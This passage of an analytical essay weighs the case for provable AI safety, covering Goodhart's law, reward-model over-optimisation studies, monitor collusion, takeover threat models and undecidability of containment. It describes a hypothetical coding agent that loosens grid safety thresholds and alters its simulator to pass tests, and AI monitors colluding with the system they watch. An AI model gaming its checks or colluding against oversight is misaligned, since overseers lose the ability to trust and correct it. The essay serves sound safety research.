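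Supporters of theory can answer that experiments provide plenty of feedback, but about the wrong system. Yudkowsky points out that people can learn only from experiments that do not kill everyone when they fail. The AIs in those experiments are too weak to take over, and if they reason correctly, they know it. Lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* makes a similar point about approaching the danger gradually. If you fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, setting off one a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, does not make the full-sized test safe.

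This is a serious limit on testing, but it does not follow that a theory of idealised agents would do better. The same essay draws on its author's years at an engineering firm to describe how engineers build things that have to work the first time. Colleagues there worked on a component for the Parker Solar Probe. They could not test it inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, but it worked. Engineers doing this kind of work start with a detailed model of how a component works, then expose the component to radiation, heat and other stresses. The tests are meant to produce measurements they can compare with the model, so that a mismatch reveals something the model leaves out.

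That success depended on theory, but the theory described the actual component, and every test could have proved it wrong. A theorem about AIXI has neither advantage, because nobody can run AIXI. The essay's author thinks AI needs the same depth of understanding but does not know how to get it.

Yudkowsky gives the example of the Mars Observer probe, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics very well and had planned the mission for years, but this did not prevent the failure. A proof about an idealised agent therefore offers little reassurance about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should try to build one with anything like present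 methods.

### Adding safety afterwards

Someone who begins by imagining a finished superintelligence may look for a safety mechanism to attach to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe this as trying to swerve towards safety at the end instead of steering towards it along the way. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. For example, the designers of many early Internet protocols gave little thought to security, and the resulting problems persist. Adding safety features late costs more and is sometimes impossible.

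Starting early also gives people time to find mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Another mathematician showed that the proof was wrong eleven years later. A safety proof finished shortly before the launch of a superintelligence would get much less scrutiny than that before the launch.

The retrofitting criticism does not apply very well to MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent with no incentive to get past a barrier, which is close to the opposite of adding a barrier to an existing agent. They began this work in 2014, long before there was an agent that needed one. If corrigibility has to be part of an AI's goals from the beginning, the theoretical work of defining a corrigible goal has to come before other safety work.

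Designing safety in early helps only if the people who eventually build the system use the design. A company that trains neural networks could use very little of a design for an agent like AIXI in its next model. If the company later decided that it needed the design's protections, it would have to retrofit them. Work on current models carries the opposite risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge, because a new architecture could make much of it obsolete. The 75% figure doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from a report on buying aircraft, where everyone knows which product is in development. Nobody knows whether today's language models are an early stage of superintelligence or a different product.

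Late repairs can also destroy the means of making further repairs. In 1982 engineers on Earth sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. Yudkowsky recounts that the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody regained contact. He concludes that being able to send corrections did not make the lander as easy to fix as a car on Earth. The story also supports the critics, because the best time to find a fault in a correction mechanism is while people can still reach the system another way.

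### Safety culture and crises

Accidents depend on institutions as well as technology. Hendrycks and Mazeika define safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs about safety of the people who create a system. They quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who calls it the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. They expect empirical researchers to build strong AI, and argue that abstract research does nothing to improve those researchers' safety culture. Work on idealised agents also takes time away from developing benchmarks and tools that developers could adopt, and from making safety features cheap enough that teams include them.

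A crisis would make this gap more obvious. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that people's actions in a crisis depend on the ideas already lying around. After an AI disaster that most people survived, governments would want measures for the systems then in use. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, might by then be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require. An untested plan that applied only to superintelligence would be of little use to regulators.

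The Chernobyl disaster may be a case where a correct analysis did not help. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, before the 1986 explosion at least two people had independently described in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode under the same conditions. The authorities judged a technical fix too expensive. The manuals included instructions to avoid those conditions, but the control system did not display the value that operators needed to follow them.

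The best counterexample to this objection comes from the critics' own paper. In a sample risk assessment, Hendrycks and Mazeika evaluate the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power. They list safety culture among its indirect benefits and predict that it will help build agreement about the importance of power-seeking. Yet the theorem concerns idealised agents, and in the appendix they deny that abstract research improves safety culture. The two passages are consistent only if the criticism applies to proposed safety mechanisms and not to theorems about dangers. That distinction is reasonable, but it exempts much of the theory, including the Löbian obstacle and the proofs that simple shutdown rewards fail.

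Theorists have also reached policymakers without offering them a mechanism. Yudkowsky reports that members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often understand immediately what he means by having only one chance, though this is only his impression. An idea can be useful in a crisis without being tested engineering, and MIRI's proposal to halt development is one such idea that is already available.

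Empirical research doesn't automatically change a company's culture, either. A reader who replied to Hendrycks and Woodside asked who would enforce a safety culture while Google competes with Facebook and the United States with China, since a careful developer could lose to a reckless one. Neither better benchmarks nor better theorems solve that enforcement problem.

### What is another nine worth?

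The critics' alternative to complete safety is to keep adding nines of reliability, each of which cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a deliberately simple model to argue that this is very valuable. If a permanent catastrophe has the same probability $q$ every year, the expected time until it happens is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\,q\,(1-q)^{t-1}=\frac{1}{q}$$

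Cutting the risk from 1% a year to 0.1% therefore raises the expected time from 100 years to 1,000. Each further tenfold cut multiplies the expected time by ten, so Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the returns do not diminish steeply.

They do diminish on other measures, such as the chance of getting through the next century.

| Yearly risk | Expected time to catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years |
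|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% |

Cutting the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% adds 54 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, while cutting it further to 0.01% adds only about 9. Other dangers also limit the benefit. If something unrelated to AI poses a 0.5% yearly risk of permanent catastrophe, the first cut raises the expected time until catastrophe from about 67 years to 167, and the second raises it only to 196.

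The model also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. Suppose instead that one deployment decides everything, and there is no danger afterwards if it goes well. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% then saves the world in nine more cases out of a hundred, while cutting it further to 0.1% adds less than one. The first improvements are the most valuable, and lowering the chance of failure from 50% to 35% would be worth more than lowering it from 10% to zero.

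A single decisive deployment does not make safety all-or-nothing. Hendrycks and Woodside note that although humanity either survives or does not, its probability of survival can be anything from zero to one. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith observes that even a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might contain deadly poison, but people don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely.

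If developers can deploy an AI only once, they cannot measure the reliability of that deployment beforehand. A success rate applies only to the conditions in which somebody measured it. In a comment below *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, its author imagines a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be 10% reliable, or even 0%, in cold rain. Similarly, developers could improve an AI's reliability in tests for years without learning how reliable it would be once it was able to take over. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that people might be unable to recover if they lost control of a strong AI.

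There may also be more than one decisive deployment. Carlsmith notes that after the first AI capable of taking over, developers might build an even more powerful one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that if this continues without end, the chance of failure has to shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ counts the deployments. Suppose that deployment $n$ fails with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first $N$ deployments is

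$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is down to 1% after 99 of them. If the risks are the squares of those numbers, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is one half. The commenter's condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, because the risks must add up to a finite total.

Adding one nine of reliability with each deployment meets this condition. If the first deployment has a 10% risk, the second 1%, the third 0.1% and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is about 89%. If reliability stayed at any fixed level, however high, a deployment would eventually fail. But adding a nine every time may be too much to expect. A commenter on the high-reliability essay, who has worked on large cloud computing systems, says that after about three nines, the cost of each additional nine grows faster than the benefit.

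### Learning something and learning enough

The argument has continued in 2026, though it is now less about proof and more about what people can learn from weaker AIs. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He writes that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that this probability depends substantially on preparation with less capable systems. Such preparation includes alignment research on those systems, protecting the wider world against attack, and getting the systems to do useful safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky identifies ways preparation can fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

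Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that people can learn from weaker AIs. One of them compares the dispute to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover this month's rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling pictures brings in money. Another commenter thinks the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weak systems applies to strong ones, and that Yudkowsky's essay gives no way to estimate this.

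Much depends on that estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence would have ten serious faults, and that work on earlier systems gives developers an independent chance of finding and fixing each one.

| Chance of fixing each fault | Chance of fixing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a system had ten faults, and its developers had learned enough to have an independent 90% chance of fixing each one, they would still probably leave at least one. If any remaining fault is certain to be fatal, their chance of success is 35%. If each remaining fault has only a 10% chance of causing disaster, their chance of success is 90%.

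## Will a powerful optimiser find every flaw?

An unfixed flaw does harm only if something triggers it. The case for proof depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would trigger every flaw, because its search for high-scoring plans would be wide enough to find any gap between its goal and what people want. But it might miss some flaws, gain little from others, or meet resistance when it tried to exploit them.

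### A tendency and a certainty

People usually support this assumption with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising his version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

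Neither of these versions of Goodhart's law predicts disaster. If a school starts teaching to the test, its marks become a poor guide to what pupils know, but the pupils may know as much as before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, as opposed to the strong form, in which it is harmful.

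Arguments about superintelligence often need an even stronger claim, that optimising any imperfect measure hard enough ends in catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that this goes far beyond what Goodhart wrote, and would imply that there is no safe way to direct a powerful AI. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends a similar position, arguing that any measure of human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default, and nobody can tell in advance where it will begin. It concludes that developers should limit how hard they optimise, which is a different remedy from proving that a system is safe.

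### Attack and defence

Hendrycks and Woodside object that such arguments are based on an attacker whose ability grows without limit and a defender whose ability stays the same. If AI becomes far more capable, the systems that check it can too. The important factors are the gap between the two and which is improving faster.

Suppose an attacker and a defender are both looking for the same flaw, and they find flaws at average rates $a$ and $d$. The attacker gets there first with probability

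$$\frac{a}{a+d}$$

Making both a million times faster doesn't change either side's chance of finding a given flaw first, which supports Hendrycks and Woodside. But the defender has to find every flaw before the attacker does. If there are 100 flaws and the defender is 99 times as fast as the attacker, the defender succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If any one flaw is fatal, a defender who is only as fast as the attacker will almost certainly lose.

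Besides finding flaws, the defender can set up counterweights to the optimiser. Companies pursue profit, but they rarely hire assassins to kill their rivals' executives, because governments watch for and punish the worst ways of making money. The framers of the US constitution assumed that every official would be ambitious and set officials to check one another. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest similar counterweights for AI, such as watchdog systems, lie detectors and filters that block attempts to seek power. They read Goodhart's law as a reason to build counterweights that adapt. They also accept that none of these would restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others, so they think it extremely important that no single AI gets that far ahead.

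### One superintelligence or several

This is why they object to research that imagines a single superintelligence working against humanity. There might be several, and some could restrain one that went rogue. They add that an AI could threaten human survival before it was superintelligent, if it were better than people at only a few things, such as designing biological weapons.

The main reply is that the AIs might collude. Systems with different goals could each gain more by dividing control among themselves than by protecting people, and copies of the same model might have no reason to report one another. Hendrycks and Woodside propose to make collusion less likely through work on AI honesty and on the incentives each system faces.

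A small chance of collusion can cancel most of the benefit of extra monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three are colluding with the AI they are supposed to watch. The share of harmful actions that get through rises to

$$0.05 + 0.95\times0.001 \approx 5.1\%$$

Adding a hundred more monitors would not bring it below 5% unless the additions also made collusion harder.

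A lone superintelligence is therefore only one possibility, but the objection doesn't show that several would be safe. Whether one AI will pull far ahead depends partly on how quickly AI improves and who controls it, and safety researchers can't settle the question by choosing a different model.

### Rules and judges

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for the stronger reading by analogy with tax law. People have been writing tax law for thousands of years, and multinational companies still find ways around it. Russell expects a system more intelligent than its designers to similarly get around any restriction they impose.

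Hendrycks and Woodside reply that tax law is unusually easy to game because it consists of precise rules, which a government needs to process hundreds of millions of returns predictably. Other areas of law rely on standards, such as whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith, and a judge or jury decides whether a case meets them. When a guilty person escapes a murder conviction, the reason is usually missing evidence and hardly ever a loophole in the definition of homicide. Neural networks can learn vague concepts such as reasonableness, so an AI judge could apply standards to another AI's behaviour.

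This would help designers with a problem that lawyers also face. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which routinely have gaps because their drafters don't foresee every circumstance that matters. A judge can deal with a gap in a contract when it turns up.

Hendrycks and Woodside add the condition that the optimiser must not be too much more intelligent than the judge. A judge can also have loopholes. Many developers already train language models against a judge called a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, rather than applying a written rule. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. Whether a loophole like that ruins the result depends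 on the kind of errors the judge makes.

### Errors with thin and heavy tails

Suppose that each option has a true value $V$, and that a judge gives it the score $U = V + X$, where $X$ is the judge's error. In the simplest case, value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show,

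$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With equal variances, the expected value is half the score. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring option out of a thousand scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3 on average, while the best out of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The optimiser exploits the judge's errors, which make up half of the winning score, but a harder search still gives a better result.

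The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then, under mild further conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X\ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Insisting on an extremely high score is no better than picking an option at random. This happens, for example, if the value has the same normal distribution but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$.

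| Lowest score accepted | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps, but strict selection loses the gain. An error above 100 has a probability of one in a million, while a value above even 10 is practically impossible, so a score of 100 almost always comes from a mistake. This problem can't be detected from the judge's average accuracy, since the heavy-tailed error in the table has a variance of 0.75, smaller than the normal error's.

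Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty usually grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, a model could behave normally except for one output in a million, which the judge overrates by 100 million. Its average score would rise by about 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.00004.

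They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Future rewards may be different, especially if they come from the outside world, where heavy tails are common (in financial returns, for instance). Developers could cap the reward, but then a trading agent's reward would no longer depend on how large its biggest losses were.

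A guaranteed limit on the error would be much better than a thin tail. If the judge is never wrong by more than $\delta$, even a perfect optimiser chooses an option within $2\delta$ of the best one. The best option scores at least its value minus $\delta$, the chosen option scores at least as much, and at most $\delta$ of the chosen option's score is error. An unlimited search would then find every flaw but do little damage. But the limit has to hold for every option the optimiser might consider, the same demanding condition that Nayebi's theorem places on learned scores.

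### When errors favour bad options

In the heavy-tailed example, the optimiser becomes useless but not destructive. It can do worse if the judge's errors depend on how good the options are.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of value. The judge is exact about options worth more than 1 or less than −1, and makes normally distributed errors about the mediocre ones in between. The very highest scores then nearly always belong to mediocre options, because only they can be overrated. They say the expected value of the selected option approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, since the options closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, but their point still holds because no amount of selection raises the expected value beyond that level.

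Optimisation can also be harmful when everything is normally distributed. If value and error have covariance $c$, the expected value of an option with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2c}$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that optimisation stays beneficial in this case, but they assume that the value varies more than the error. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. Suppose the value has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, so the judge tends to overrate bad options and underrate good ones. An option that scores 8 is then worth −2 on average. A judge might behave like this if it marked down honest reports of failure and rewarded confident false reports.

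With heavy tails, the same kind of link can drive the value to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where the value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and where large errors occur mainly when the value is small. For one choice of parameters, options that score above a high threshold $m$ are worth only about $1/m^2$ on average.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also be perfectly accurate yet leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy covers only some attributes of the world. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force the robot to make trade-offs.

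One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement, diversity and well-being start high, and none of the four can fall below zero.

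| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. It later does harm, and the last 1% of improvement in the proxy removes about 12% of the true utility.

The main theorem gives conditions under which this always happens and the loss has no limit. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall very low. Optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough then brings utility to or below any given level, however low. The first condition typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or takes more and more resources to increase.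 It fails if resources convert from one attribute to another at a fixed rate that matches how much people value each. Cutting well-being to raise revenue would then cause no overall loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe solutions, which fit Hendrycks and Woodside's view that people should keep refining an AI's goals. If the robot leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. A superintelligence might well break the last two conditions. If the robot might waste resources in the worst possible way, the best guaranteed result is zero, which people get by switching it off immediately.

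### How much would people have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving the stronger reading. It considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In its example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would pose less of a risk because it would struggle to get a change accepted.

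Their theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. In simplified notation, it is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,q)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable value, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and $q$ is roughly what people would get if the agent maximised an arbitrary objective. $D(v\,\|\,q)$ measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $v$ differs from one that does so with probability $q$. The quantity $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

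The result depends heavily on the numbers. With $v = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is a small dataset, although meeting the minimum would not guarantee safety. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is far less likely to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues think such conditions are realistic. They estimate that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of them in case the first ones were unattainable.

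The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues doubt that more realistic generalisation would change the conclusion, but leave most of that question to future work. This leaves a large gap, since neural networks are useful mainly because they generalise.

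A theorem called Goldilocks' Law shows that an objective containing even a little information about people's preferences can improve on an agent's default policies, as long as some of those policies are better than others and the agent optimises the objective only mildly.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

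They used two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The true score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, returns to its starting level at $d = 5$, and keeps falling after that. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more, though they compared only two sizes.

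Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This is some evidence against Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but the prediction relied on a gold model to measure the true score. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

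If the proxy's errors had been light-tailed and independent of true value, true scores would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. They think the most likely explanation for the fall in true scores is that error and value were linked, and the answers the proxy overrated were bad in other ways.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning made a legal reasoning model worse almost from the start. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test of 320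 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Training can also create new faults. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, using a check on the answers that was more trustworthy than those rewards. In some settings, the gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that failed this check.

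*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most careful update of the 2022 experiment. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, $M$, ranges from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with $\log M$ fitted about as well, but growth in line with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with $\log M$, so that developers optimise harder only when they have the data to support it. They selected from at most 8,192 answers per question and did not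 train the language model itself, so the result is only weak evidence about much stronger optimisation.

These experiments mostly use a judge that stays fixed while the optimiser searches for its mistakes. Hendrycks and Woodside want one that adapts. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by supposing that developers retrain the proxy on fresh feedback $k$ times during a run. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time, the final true score rises by

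$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from 50 to 100. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Developers may also be able to detect over-optimisation as it happens. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the language model's internal activations differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses.

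### When to assume the worst

An optimiser can cause a disaster after finding only some of the flaws, or find many and do no serious harm. Assuming the worst makes sense when an AI can choose from an enormous range of actions, nobody can correct its target in time, and a single bad choice is irreversible. It makes even more sense if the target leaves out something important or its largest errors favour bad options. A superintelligence that had escaped its monitors and was pursuing a fixed measure of success would probably meet all these conditions.

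A chatbot that picks the best of 16 drafts searches so little that it runs into hardly any of the flaws in the judge that scores them. Its developers can also retrain the judge when they notice too many apologies in the chatbot's answers. Reducing the judge's mistakes is worthwhile for a system like this, even if a far stronger optimiser might defeat the improved judge.

The hard cases are future systems that are more capable than people but still face other AIs of similar ability. The danger depends on how attack compares with defence and on whether the AIs collude, and researchers can't determine either from a theorem about one unlimited optimiser. Extrapolating today's curves is also unreliable, because the models they measure were not trying to deceive their judges. If a failure could be permanent, developers have good reason to plan for the worst case until they have better evidence.

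If an optimiser will exploit every flaw in its target, then proving that an AI maximises its specification also proves that it will exploit every flaw in that specification. The results on limited optimisation suggest that it would be more useful to guarantee limits on how hard the AI searches, what it can change, or its ability to stop people from correcting it.

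## Can complete safety be proved at all?

Even a modest guarantee, such as a limit on what an AI can change, needs a proof. Some computer scientists argue that a result Alan Turing published in 1936 rules out any such proof for a superintelligence. Other critics accept that proofs are possible, but doubt that they would apply to the physical world or that anyone would have the resources to produce them.

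### No checker can judge every program

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it could not work for every program.

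Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, turn this into a result about harm. Imagine a checker that always reports correctly whether running a given program will harm humans. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, so that this step harms nobody.
2. It harms humans.

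The new program gets to the second step only if the first one finishes, so

$$\mathsf{Harm}(\text{new program}) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

The argument does not depend on how harm is defined. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends it to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can always decide which programs have it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this applies to superintelligence itself, so no general procedure can recognise a superintelligent program either.

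"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" concludes that containment is impossible, but it defines containment very strictly. A control strategy must stop the program when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that never let any program run would prevent all harm but fail this definition. The theorem shows that no strategy can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, but it does not rule out blocking every harmful program along with some harmless ones.

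A theorem from November 2026 describes this asymmetry more exactly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. A program must never perform a certain forbidden action, called "opening the safe". The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must support each verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check.

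Violations are easy to certify by giving the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, since anyone can run the program for that long and watch it happen. But any set of rules that approves only safe programs must miss some of them. For example, consider a program that searches for a certificate that the rules approve it, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules approved this program, it would open the safe, so it would be unsafe. Since the rules approve only safe programs, they never approve this one, so its search never ends and the safe stays shut.

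This program is only slightly longer than the rules it defeats. When Pérez-Acle built versions for four simple checkers, each was at most 949 characters longer than the checker's code. The gatekeeper could add a rule to approve the program, but the enlarged set of rules would fail on another program of the same kind.

Other programs are hard to certify for less contrived reasons. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tries the even numbers in order and opens the safe at the first exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle used this example. There is no exception below $4\times10^{18}$, so the program would pass any realistic test.

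Some requirements are even harder to verify, such as the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. No set of proof rules can confirm every case in which a program meets this requirement, or every case in which it doesn't. A program that has not answered yet might still answer at the next step.

A time limit makes every such question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the full time and see what it does. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case, since a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts before time runs out. Real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are decidable in principle, but a machine with just 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2\times10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

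Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Watching a program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Difficult cases are therefore rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. This offers limited reassurance if the programs are written by a superintelligence that wants its code approved. A gatekeeper that rejects everything it can't certify would still be safe from such an author, but it would also reject some useful programs.

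### Designing for proof

These theorems concern methods that must work for every program, so they do not show that any particular program lacks a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their result with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most symbols a simple machine with a given number of states can write before it halts. No general method solves this problem, and in 2016 the answer for five states was unknown because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that needed only enough arguments to cover the five-state machines.

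Developers can also choose to build a system that is easy to prove things about. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They recommend starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Developers can build any number of systems with the property this way, without having to determine which other systems have it.

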